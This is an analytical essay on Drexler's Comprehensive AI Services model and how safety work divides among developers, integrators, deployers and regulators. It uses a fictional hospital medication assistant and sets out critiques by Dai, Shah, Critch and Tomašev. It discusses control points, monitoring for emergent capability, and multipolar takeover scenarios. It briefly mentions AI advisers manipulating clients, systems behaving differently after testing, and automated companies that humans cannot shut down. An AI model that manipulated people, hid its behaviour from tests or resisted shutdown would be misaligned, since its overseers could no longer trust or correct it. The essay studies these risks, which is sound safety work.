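# Who must keep AI safe when it is built from many narrow services

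## What it means to build AI from many services

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a collection of limited AI systems, some of which build new systems when a new need comes up. No single system has to be able to do everything.

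The model matters for safety because a system's structure affects how people can test, watch and stop it. Drexler thinks separate services make this easier. Others doubt it, and the two sides disagree partly about which work to count. The term "safety burden" covers all the work that keeps a system from causing serious harm, whoever does it.

### A service and its three limits

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a limited result for a given task, using limited resources in limited time. Drexler's phrase was "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A glossary entry on LessWrong, an online forum used by AI safety researchers, bases its definition on this phrase and contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

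Drexler's favourite example is machine translation, which turns text in one language into text in another. The system works only on the passage it is given, uses only the computing power the operator allots, and stops when the translation is done. Drexler describes such a system in programming terms, as a function from one string of text to another. He points out that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and argues that more intelligence would not broaden that goal.

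None of the three limits applies to knowledge. A service that translates chemistry textbooks does better if it knows some chemistry, and Drexler says that psychology, philosophy, history and engineering would help too. He also cites a 2016 study in which Google's researchers trained one model on 12 language pairs. The model had 278 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), no more than their model for a single pair, and it came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. So "narrow" describes a service's job, and the model behind it may be large and hold information on almost anything.

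A service may also act in the world. The LessWrong entry counts some reinforcement learning agents (systems that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward) as services, provided they work in episodes with a beginning and an end. Drexler likewise treats agents as one class of product among others. He argues specifically against a unified agent, meaning a single AI system that uses all its abilities to pursue open-ended goals over a long time. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) uses "unified agent" for the rival that any collection of services would have to match.

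Suppose a publisher wants to sell its books abroad. A translation service takes a book and returns it in Spanish. A unified agent with the goal of raising foreign sales might translate the book, but it might also choose the titles, set the prices, buy advertising and bargain with printers, and it would still be pursuing that goal next year.

The two designs also differ in where new abilities come from. If the publisher wants Welsh translations, a unified agent of the classic kind would add the ability itself, because it contains the machinery for gaining new abilities as well as its own goals. In Drexler's model, the Welsh translator is a separate product. Some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others design and train a candidate, others test it, and others monitor it in use and collect feedback for the next version. The finished translator contains none of this machinery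 and doesn't change until its developers replace it. Drexler regards the whole collection of services as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) because it can keep producing services for whatever people ask, even if no single service has general abilities.

He also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. The definitions describe two ends of a range, and a real product can fall between them.

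### Where the idea came from

Drexler was answering a literature that pictured superintelligence as one goal-directed mind. As he recounts it, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any human intellect and could design still better machines. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explored why such a machine might be dangerous, since staying in existence, improving its own thinking and acquiring resources would help it achieve a wide range of final goals. In conversation around 1990, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had given the example of a machine that aims to play the best possible chess and so has a reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler objected that researchers had modelled intelligence in general on an idealised human decision maker, while the AI around them was coming out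 of ordinary research and development as a growing stock of tools for particular tasks. He did not claim that a single goal-directed superintelligence was impossible. He circulated his reply as a series of online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, then gathered them into the report, which is why it reads as forty loosely connected chapters.

### Foundation models, orchestrators and alignment

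The report says little about foundation models, as the later essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Adapting may mean fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, or just writing instructions in plain language. Their examples included GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that did passably on many tasks nobody had explicitly trained it for. Researchers still start from this definition. For example, *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) treats usefulness across many tasks as the most important property in the definition.

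Foundation models complicate the picture of separate services because developers don't need to train a new model from scratch for each task. Two services with different names, prices and owners may be the same model given different instructions. The essay's author had the impression from Drexler's report that developers would train a new model for every task in the economy.

The services also need an orchestrator, a component that splits a job into tasks, sends them to services and combines the results. Drexler had already expected some services to specialise in coordinating others, and *E³-Orch* (2026) describes how a current orchestrator works. Given a request, it sets an intermediate objective and breaks this into subtasks. It records which subtasks must wait for others and chooses an agent for each from a pool, based on the agent's abilities, cost and tools. Subtasks that do not depend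 on one another run at the same time. The orchestrator then combines the results and either begins another round or gives a final answer.

Putting the results together may be the weak spot. In *SwarmBench* (2026) a language model graded orchestrators on how well they split a job, assigned the pieces and combined what came back, and current models did better at assigning than at combining. (Grades from a language model are softer evidence than a count of correct answers.)

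Orchestrators differ in how much they do themselves. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes an arrangement, supported by programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in which a main agent hands subtasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own context (the text the model works from) and a short list of permitted tools. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent can either delegate a subtask or act on its surroundings directly. By the definitions above, an orchestrator that passes work along until it has answered one request is itself a service. But an orchestrator with a standing goal, its own tools and no point at which it has to stop is hard to tell from a unified agent, even if a dozen services do most of the work.

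Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what people intend. A translation service is aligned if it translates faithfully. A unified agent must also have the right overall goal, since a slightly wrong one would affect everything it does. Drexler held that putting all human purposes into one agent's goals makes alignment harder, though he expected many of the same problems to recur in a world of services.

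Alignment is only part of keeping AI services safe. A perfectly aligned translation service can still leak a confidential contract because somebody left a password on a public server. Safety also depends on security, staff training, monitoring and recalling faulty versions.

### An invented example: the hospital's medication assistant

The hospital in this example and its suppliers are fictional. The hospital uses an AI assistant that helps doctors prescribe medicines. The assistant looks to doctors like one program with one window to type in, but it has four parts.

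| Part | Task | What it can use | When it stops | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record reader | Find weight, allergies, kidney results and current medicines | Read access to one patient's record | When it returns the list | Vendor 1 |
| Dose calculator | Work out a dose for a given drug | The figures it receives and its own dosing rules | When it returns the dose | Vendor 2 |
| Ordering service | Send an order to the pharmacy | Write access to the pharmacy's system | When the pharmacy's system accepts or rejects the order | The hospital |
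| Orchestrator | Split the doctor's request, call the other parts, combine their results | The other three parts and a large laboratory's foundation model | When it has dealt with the request | The integrator |

A doctor asks for an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. The orchestrator gets the patient's details from the record reader, passes the relevant figures to the dose calculator, and uses the resulting dose to write a draft order with a short explanation. The doctor reads and confirms the draft, and the ordering service sends it to the pharmacy, perhaps a minute after the doctor's request.

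Several organisations contributed to what happened in that minute. A developer builds a model or a service. Vendor 1, vendor 2 and the laboratory are all developers, though possibly nobody at the laboratory knows that its model is used in a hospital. An integrator joins services into one product. The integrator here is the company that built the orchestrator, wrote the instructions for the foundation model and decided which part receives which data. A deployer puts the product to use in its real setting. The hospital is the deployer, and it decides which wards get the assistant, which patients the assistant covers and how much time a doctor has to read a draft. A regulator is a public authority that sets rules for the others and can enforce them, but doesn't build or run any of the parts.

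One organisation can hold several of these roles. The hospital deploys the whole assistant and also runs the ordering service, and if its own staff wrote that service, it is a developer too. If the laboratory sold a finished medication assistant directly to hospitals, it would be both developer and integrator. Organisations in different roles also know different things about the product. Vendor 2 knows every detail of the dosing rules but never sees a patient. The hospital does see patients, but it cannot inspect how the laboratory trained its model.

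### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether building the assistant from services makes it safer includes at least three others, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to the rest. One small job, for example, is to make sure that the weight used to calculate a dose is recent. A child in hospital for two months may have lost several kilograms since anyone last entered a weight.

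Building AI from many services can reduce or increase the total amount of safety work. Vendor 2 saves work by testing its calculator thoroughly once and selling the tested version to two hundred hospitals. But the calculator takes patients' weights from a record reader that another company built, so someone now has to check what passes between them. Nobody can tell from the number of parts alone which effect is larger.

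Safety work can move from one place to another even if the total stays the same. If one company had built the whole assistant, its engineers could have put the check on the weight wherever they liked. In the version with four parts, the record reader could return a date with every weight, the calculator could reject old figures, or the integrator could have the orchestrator ask the doctor. If none of these happens, a nurse weighs the child again, which moves the job out of the software.

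Who must do the safety work depends partly on who has the information, access and money, and partly on law and fairness. Whoever ends up doing the work is not necessarily the one who should. The hospital may end up checking weights only because both vendors' contracts exclude the job, even though vendor 1 could have done it for every customer at little cost. Each party may also assume that another is doing the work, so that no one does it.

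Building an assistant from several services can reduce the total safety work but leave more of it to the hospital, as some made-up figures show. Suppose an assistant from a single company needs 100 days of safety work a year, of which the company does 90 and the hospital 10. The assistant with four parts needs only 80: 20 from the vendors and the laboratory, 25 from the integrator and 35 from the hospital. The total has fallen by a fifth, but the hospital's work has more than tripled. If the hospital has staff for only 15 of its 35 days, patients may be worse off than before, despite the lower total.

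Drexler writes that services reframe a range of AI risks without eliminating them, which mostly means that the safety work moves elsewhere. He adds that the remaining problems are perhaps more tractable, which is a guess about the total amount of work. He also suggests in his preface that what AI systems might choose to do is the more manageable problem, and that what people choose to do with them deserves more attention. In the hospital, those people would be the vendors, the integrator, the managers and the doctors, and his suggestion leaves open how they should divide the work.

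## The case that separate services make AI safer

Drexler's argument has four steps. The first two are about how a service would behave, and the last two are about what people can do while building one.

### A limited task leaves nothing to gain from power

Drexler wants to answer a fear that rests on two theses in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that five intermediate goals would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that pursued these hard enough would resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

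Drexler disputes neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence, but he uses the first to show the limits of the second. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, a superintelligent system can have a goal that it completes within hours. Bostrom's reasoning applies to goals that concern the future, and many useful tasks hardly do. An agent with the goal of raising a publisher's foreign sales year after year loses future sales if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. For a service that has one chapter to translate, running for longer or gaining a second data centre would add nothing to the translation, so any effort spent on either would be wasted.

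Drexler's argument depends as much on the limits on time and computing power as on the small task. Minsky's chess machine had a very narrow subject, but its goal was to play the best possible chess, so there was no limit to how much hardware was worth using.

Drexler finds it hard to name a limited human goal that some other arrangement would serve better than tasks like that. He takes up an example from Soares, another writer on AI safety, who imagined a superintelligent system with the job of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal would stop the system from stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies that medical research is already a collection of smaller jobs. One system can run particular experiments in a particular laboratory, another can write up the results, and people can oversee both. The supporting jobs are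 limited too, such as asking users what they want, choosing a system, supplying its resources and checking its work.

Drexler does expect something like Bostrom's five goals to appear across the economy as a whole. Companies scrap software that keeps breaking, so the software still in use tends to keep itself running. Competition improves the hardware. He calls such tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and warns against inferring a will behind them. The distinction is sound but only partly reassuring, because an economy can do serious damage without a will, and there would be no single component to repair.

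### Optimisation can remove what a task does not need

Developers optimise a system when they search for the version that scores best on some measure. Drexler argues that strong optimisation can make an AI system safer when its task is limited, because a system optimised for one task can become less capable at others. A car optimised for racing, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Writers on AI risk have often treated strong optimisation as a danger in itself, because a system with a badly chosen goal does more harm the more effectively it pursues that goal.

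He gives no formula, but his conditions come to something like this:

score = value of the result − *a* × computing used − *b* × unwanted side effects

The score counts a result's value only within a set time, place and scope. If a translation system could also plan routes for lorries, that ability would use computing power without improving the translation, so a version without it would score higher. The harder developers optimise, the less room they leave for abilities the task doesn't need. They can also set *a*, the price of computing used in the score, well above the real price to keep the system small.

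Part of the appeal is that developers need not foresee every bad plan. Planning an elaborate deception of the user would take computing power and knowledge of the world that the task doesn't require, so pressure to save resources works against even plans that nobody thought to forbid. The same reasoning applies to the systems that design services. Designing a good translator on given machines within a given time is also a limited task, and so is designing the system that designs the translator.

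However, if the task is to make as much money as possible, with no end date and no penalty for side effects, Drexler himself says that stronger optimisation makes things worse. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a side effect and measure it before *b* can make a difference. In the hospital, for example, a dose calculator that scores well on speed and accuracy may still produce so many warnings that doctors stop reading them. Optimisation won't remove the warnings unless the score includes a penalty for them.

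### Six points of control

Neural networks store what they have learned as long lists of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret. Drexler thinks it unwise to assume this will change, so he lists six controls that developers can apply from outside.

| Point of control | What developers do | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | Choose and record the information that goes in | The subjects a system can know about |
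| Model distillation | Rebuild the system as small as possible while it still passes its tests | The amount of information it can hold |
| Checkpoint and restart | Save a copy and go back to it after a task | What it carries over from one task to the next |
| Focused curricula | Train it on one kind of task | The range of its skills |
| Specialist composition | Join several specialists for a complex job | How much any one part has to be able to do |
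| Optimisation as a constraint | Charge for computing and side effects | Spare capacity for anything off the task |

Most of these come from an earlier proposal, Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). MDL stands for minimum description length, which is roughly the size of the shortest complete description of something. Drexler imagined an AI system that can already improve other AI systems. Its developers give it a second system, possibly a copy of itself, and ask for the most compact version that can still learn whatever anyone teaches it. This version would leave out vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach again later, along with most of biology and history. It could not work these out for itself, since nobody can guess Chinese words, for example, from general principles.

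Plans to act on the outside world should also disappear, because a specific plan has to contain specific facts about the world. A hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery that it needs for learning. Drexler's answer is that the rebuilt version would use new, simpler machinery, so the developers could discard the old machinery without understanding it. They would then teach the nearly empty learner one speciality and keep a record of what they taught. This was a thought experiment about machines that didn't exist, and it assumed that the system doing the rebuilding would do so honestly. Drexler suggested starting from a version saved before any trouble to make that more likely.

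Checkpoint and restart is much closer to ordinary practice. After working out one patient's dose, the hospital's calculator can begin the next from the same saved state. It so cannot accumulate information about the hospital over months, and the ward keeps using the version that the testers approved.

Limits on information also carry over from part to part. If the record reader never receives patients' home addresses, the orchestrator cannot get them from it, even if the two exchange messages in a code that nobody can read. If developers train the dose calculator with access to a good drug database, it has little need to develop its own internal version, and they can see when it uses the database. Drexler calls the wider idea a kind of mind reading. A system that organises food production will call on services for cooking and delivery. If it calls on a service that synthesises nerve poisons,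 someone should investigate, and they can notice the request without understanding the system's internals.

Separate parts are also easier to test. Developers can try a component in several settings and reuse it once they trust it. They can test a model that predicts people's preferences without worrying that it is part of an agent with a reason to fool them. Independent developers can submit rival designs and attack one another's. This works only if the systems involved don't collude, and Drexler proposes conditions meant to prevent collusion.

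Drexler acknowledges that these controls have limits. In 2015 he wrote that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from a sample of informal knowledge about the world. A system that proves theorems doesn't need to know about politics or geography, but a service that reads doctors' notes learns a good deal about people whether or not its developers intend it to. For jobs that need broad knowledge, such as translation, he relies on training the system for the task rather than restricting what it knows. He also says that listing possible controls does not show that any of them is necessary or sufficient.

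### People can guide development at each stage

The services model keeps development separate from the finished service, as with the publisher's Welsh translator, so people can inspect what each stage produces. They can reject a design before training begins, or withdraw a service after it has performed badly for a month.

Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved in AI research. They participate when they do some of the work themselves, which may slow it down. They guide it when they set objectives and judge results. They monitor it when they watch the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that they can step in. Guidance and monitoring can take place outside the research, so a company could automate nearly all of its research and keep both. This is Drexler's answer to the usual objection that people are slow and that companies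 in a race will leave them out.

This answer is convincing for basic research into things like algorithms and training methods. But Drexler explicitly leaves out applications that act directly on the world, where most people would encounter the danger. The hospital's medication assistant is one such application, and a company that skips three months of testing it with doctors reaches the market three months sooner.

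For applications, he argues instead that human oversight makes the product better. His main example is engineering design. A conversational service finds out what the client wants, and another turns that into a technical specification. Others generate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. People compare the surviving designs and decide what to build, and experience with the finished product improves the next round. Any of these services could be far more capable than a human engineer, but none has the job of improving itself or bringing about some overall state of the world. A client who asks questions and changes her mind along the way is more likely to get what she needs, so a sensible firm would want her involved even if safety were no concern.

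Drexler also expects AI to help with oversight. Developers could train a model on news, law, history and fiction to predict what people would approve of. Such a model could flag a plan to kidnap patients for cancer research, because anyone can see from the description what is wrong with it. It would miss a drug whose side effects appear after ten years, because predicting those effects is a separate task from predicting whether people would approve of them. When the model predicts that people would care about something but can't predict whether they would approve, the system can stop and ask.

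Asking for guidance takes less effort per copy as the number of copies grows, since every copy can learn from one answer. If developers correct each new error promptly, the chance that a given error affects a particular one of *N* copies is at most 1/*N*. In a fleet of ten thousand self-driving cars, that is at most one in ten thousand per car, though the first car to encounter the error still puts anyone inside at risk.

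Human choice means little if the system giving advice manipulates the person choosing. Drexler thinks developers can address this by changing what they train an adviser to maximise. Let *p* be the probability that a client accepts a plan and *V* its value if the client does, and count a rejected plan as worth nothing. An adviser trained to produce results maximises *p* × *V*. Suppose a plan is worth 10. If the adviser presents it honestly, it has a 50% chance of acceptance and scores 5. Adding some flattery and hiding a few drawbacks raises the chance to 90% and the score to 9. If developers train the adviser on *V* alone, both presentations score 10, so manipulation doesn't improve the score. Drexler concedes that the market may still favour advisers trained on *p* × *V*, because companies earn more from advice that customers like to hear.

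### The risks Drexler leaves open

Drexler says all this would mitigate, but not solve, the problem of controlling powerful AI. He later said he had never offered the services model as a solution to alignment. In his view, some alignment problems get easier and others get harder when AI is built as separate services.

The case is modest partly because services would make dangerous agents easier to build. A collection of services that can develop almost any system can also develop a unified agent with open-ended goals. Drexler thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He expects services to come first and give people time to prepare defences, but he accepts that a carelessly built agent could still threaten humanity's existence.

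The four steps also don't stop a service from following harmful orders. A criminal can use a service that stays within its task just as well as a hospital can. Drexler hopes that advanced services will help people detect such misuse and defend against it, but he treats the policies for this as still needing study.

Services can also cause harm when no criminal is involved. One person's useful service may cost another person a job, a business or some privacy, and both may have legitimate interests. Drexler regards such conflicts as political, legal and economic questions. He also worries about services that please the people they harm. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible, which it did very well. By the standards of the first three steps, XiaoIce might count as a well-behaved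 service because it did the job its developers gave it, even though the job itself was the problem.

Drexler's last worry is that several services, connected closely enough, might begin to act together like an agent that nobody designed. He had already warned in 2015 that safe components might combine into a risky system. In the later report he asks for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on how unwanted agents behave, so that designers know what to look for. This risk leaves a large gap in the case for services, because all six points of control act on the parts or the connections between them, and developers can apply every one without knowing what the whole system will do.

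### What changed after language models

Language models were very different from anything Drexler had expected, since one general model could do the work of many specialised services. In 2023 he still thought that his abstract model fitted the facts well, because developers were adapting general models to particular tasks. But he accepted that language models had considerably weakened his argument that a single system with every ability would be needlessly complicated to build. General agents also looked easier to develop than he had thought, and he expected people to build them.

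Language models complicate the first two steps as well. Drexler observed that they have no goals of their own but can play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world, if the instructions lead them to. So even if a limited task gives a system no reason to seek power, the system may still imitate a character that seeks it. He also noticed that developers were trying to make models smaller and cheaper, as the second step predicts. But better models attracted more users, so total computing and total effect on the world increased. He did count the prediction about approval as fulfilled, since language models have a fair idea of what people approve of.

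Drexler's newer essays put less weight on the individual services and more on how they are arranged. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes an "agency architecture" modelled on how human organisations handle large projects. Competing AI systems propose plans and criticise them. People choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Further systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. Drexler added in an online comment that people need to be able to understand the proposals, but have less need to understand the processes that produced them.

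Drexler concludes from this that solving the problem of aligning a superintelligent entity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It isn't necessary because nobody has to package intelligence as an entity, and it isn't sufficient because the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first holds only if everyone who could build a dangerous entity decides against it or fails, and Drexler himself predicts in his report that someone will probably go ahead. He still calls further progress on alignment extraordinarily important, partly because better alignment makes AI more useful, and he thinks useful AI will be critical to safety. He also says that many AI risks have no technical solution.

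*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by an admirer who has followed his work for more than a decade, presents these essays as showing people what they could build so that they can choose better, and not quite as forecasts or recommendations. The guide lists some questions Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents even though capable services were available. This gap is awkward because none of the four steps gives a company a reason to turn down an agent that makes it more money.

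Drexler now believes that events support his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years and twenty-seven essays, he argues that products combining several components have become dominant, that orchestration has become central, and that the workflows the industry calls "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks. For the first point, he cites a February 2024 article from Berkeley AI Research, which reported that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. A June 2025 essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects* used the motto "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role" to include general-purpose models in this picture.

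These signs support Drexler's account of how companies would build AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the result is safer. Showing that would take something like a comparison of accidents between products made of separate services and products built around one agent. Developers also have reasons unrelated to safety for combining components, such as cost and accuracy. In a footnote to the same essay, Drexler lists the risks he thinks remain. Systems may score well without doing what their developers meant, or fail when conditions differ from those in training. They may appear aligned during tests and behave otherwise later, and people may misuse them. He calls these engineering and governance problems and denies that they follow inevitably from high capability.

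## The case that the safety work moves to the system as a whole

One can accept Drexler's picture of a world of services and still think much of the alignment work would remain. On this view, the work moves from the design of a single mind to the interactions of many systems with each other and with people. The case began with comments on Drexler's report in 2019, and researchers at Google DeepMind turned it into a detailed programme in December 2025.

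### Wei Dai's three objections

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who had read a draft of the report, disliked how it divided the subject. Drexler had suggested that what people choose to do with AI deserves more attention than what AI systems might choose to do. Dai preferred to ask how to design the combined system of people and AI to minimize total risk. He worried that Drexler's framing would let each developer reason that they only build one service, that the other services will exist anyway, and that the consequences are someone else's job. In the hospital, vendor 2 could test its dose calculator thoroughly and treat doctors who stop reading the warnings as the hospital's problem. Dai gave no evidence that developers reason this way, though interviews could show whether they do. Still, the excuse is easier to make when a product has four suppliers.

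Dai also thought the report neglected what he calls human safety problems. AI models can fail in conditions unlike their training, and people may too. They formed their habits of judgement in a world that changed fairly slowly, and AI could introduce new technologies and social situations faster than they can adjust. This is a problem for Drexler because nearly all his safeguards end with a person who judges a result, chooses a plan or corrects an error, so those safeguards would weaken together if people's judgement got worse. A model that predicts what people would approve of doesn't help much, since it would predict the bad judgements too. According to Dai, Drexler had told him that these problems were critically important, yet the finished report gave them three short paragraphs.

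Dai's other objection was about timing. Many harmful services need only narrow technical skill, while protective services often need general reasoning. A system could design a poison knowing little besides chemistry, but one that warns how a new technology will disrupt a society has to understand some politics, business and psychology. Dai therefore expected the harmful services to come first. He concluded that a world of services would be quite unsafe and hard to make safe, while a unified agent would be highly unsafe by default but might become safe through research. He held this view loosely because nobody had worked out which services depend on which, and he recommended very wide error bars until late in the process. Ngo had ended his comments on the services model by encouraging work to make it more likely. He agreed that he had not thought that recommendation through and withdrew it.

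The order in which Dai expected capabilities to arrive looks less certain now that some general reasoning has come early, and one language model can both write malicious code and criticise a plan. But protection still takes more steps than harm. A warning has to be correct, and somebody has to believe it and act on it, while a harmful service can do damage as soon as one person uses it.

### Could people build protective services as well?

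Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized Drexler's report, was more hopeful. Safety in the services model already depends on services that test, monitor and attack other services, and on services that check whether people would approve of an objective. Shah thought it would be fairly easy to add more, such as services that estimate how disruptive a new technology would be, point out people's blind spots, or warn that a plan would leave people with fewer choices later. He asked Dai which services would help most.

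Dai asked how anyone would build even one of them. Developers would have few past cases for training a system to predict how disruptive a technology will be, and lessons from those cases might not carry over. A narrow system would easily miss whatever was new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky technologies, and the reasoner could replace many of the separate services. People would also need a way to know whether to trust its answers.

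Shah admitted that he had no design. He compared the growth of services to iterated amplification, a proposed method in which an AI system repeatedly splits a hard question into smaller ones until each is easy enough for a basic system to answer. Each new service might similarly combine several that already exist. Dai thought this picture was sensible but still worried that the crucial protective services might appear only high up in the tree of services, or outside it, and that it would be hard to limit access to the simpler services lower down in the meantime. Shah agreed, and doubted that anyone disputed this.

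Dai made the stronger argument. Shah showed that protective services could be built and sold, but nothing in the services model ensures that they will arrive in time or that customers will ask for them. A hospital, for example, will pay for a more accurate dose calculator long before it pays for a study of how dose calculators change the way young doctors learn.

### Harm with no single system at fault

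Dai's objections are mostly about people and the services they build. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch looks at what happens between companies. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful users of AI rather than one. Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, even though no single person, company or system causes it.

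Critch explains the underlying idea with a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it survives interference with one member and doesn't depend on which member carries out which step. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than diverting that friend alone.

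In the main story, software companies sell an assistant that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and soon they need nothing from firms outside this "production web". One company develops an assistant for engineers that can also improve the assistant for managers. Within a few years most of the human workers have left on generous pensions.

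Goods become very cheap, which makes the danger hard to prove. American competition law mainly targets harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors lose the paper trail. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies' aims endanger them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

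Critch retells the story with different actors taking the steps. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Both versions end as badly as the original. Critch attributes this to competition, which acts as a control loop because firms that keep slow human steps lose business to firms that don't. If someone aligned or shut down one company's system, a competitor could take its place.

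Critch recommends two kinds of action and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers can give every system a strong preference against pushing people aside. Governments and industries can reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing. He says more work is needed to define how much competitive pressure is tolerable in any given industry.

These are stories, and Critch chose how they end. They also don't quite show that well-behaved parts can produce a disaster. The companies' real objectives in the main story are opaque and left over from early training, so one could blame each company's system for being misaligned. A commenter on the post asked where an aligned firm would act against its shareholders' interests, since it could automate just as fully and produce almost as efficiently. That is a good question, but it leaves out people who own no shares, and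 a firm can harm them while serving its owners faithfully, for example by draining a river they drink from.

Drexler answers worries of this kind by saying that the tropisms of a whole economy do not add up to a will. This does not meet Critch's point, because Critch's argument requires only the control loop. He declines to treat his processes as agents and warns against anthropomorphising them. Drexler's distinction does remove one fear, because competition as such cannot pretend to be harmless during an inspection, though a company might. But the companies would still be hard to stop. In Critch's version with active regulators, governments cannot shut them down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Bostrom expected a single powerful agent to resist being switched off, and here the same resistance comes from ordinary dependence.

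### General ability from a patchwork of agents

Critch's companies become dangerous through what they do to one another and to people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add that a group of systems may also become far more capable than its members. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills and tools. They name Drexler's model as a forerunner and say their contribution is to work out what such a world means for safety.

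Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of four agents that can do financial analysis together, although they say none of the four can do it alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary for the financial report.

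The example explains the idea well but is weak evidence for it. The four agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a programming environment could attempt the whole report. The argument therefore depends largely on price. A frontier model (one of the most capable available) costs too much for most tasks, and businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. If frontier models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less, but that would be a weaker reason to expect a patchwork to come first.

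The hypothesis also depends on how easily agents can find and hire one another. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to sources of data, make this easier. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could become complex faster than anyone builds safeguards. The change might come gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator into a network that already has the skills. A patchwork might not even need a central orchestrator, because agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly.

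People could also be part of the patchwork. If a group of agents set the objectives, coordinated the work, and hired people only for narrow jobs or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole system as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Involving people therefore wouldn't guarantee that a person was in charge.

### How anyone would notice

A laboratory that builds a single very capable system can test it before release, but a patchwork of narrow services may have no one moment when it becomes generally capable and no owner who is obliged to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general.

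One proposal is for monitors to track three things: the hardest tasks that the most capable groups complete, how often new collaborations produce abilities nobody had seen before, and which agents exchange information with each other. Mapping those exchanges could help monitors find small sets of agents that stay closely connected and begin to work as a lasting "intelligence core". A sudden jump in ability would be more worrying if the same group was also accumulating resources. A gradual change will not show up at any single threshold, so monitors would also have to follow trends.

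Existing methods for finding clusters come largely from the study of human social networks, and agents are harder to count than people. Someone can delete an agent and restart it, copy it, or have it act through another agent. The map also requires records from every company whose agents take part. Vendor 1 in the hospital example sees only the requests that reach its own record reader. The proposed signs are reasonable, but no ordinary supplier has the information to look for them.

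### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of protection because they expect no single measure to be enough. They imagine agents trading services inside a controlled market. They don't divide the work among developers, integrators and deployers, but the measures suggest who would have to carry them out.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples | Who would probably have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
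| Market design | Shape how agents deal with one another | Guarded connections to the outside, fees for harmful side effects, automatic halts | Whoever runs the market |
| Baseline agent safety | Make each agent reliable before it enters | Resistance to manipulation, dependable shutdown, alignment | Developers |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch new kinds of failure as they happen | Live risk indicators, staged attacks, tools for investigating accidents | The market's operator and independent overseers |
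| Regulatory mechanisms | Bring in authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | Governments, courts, insurers |

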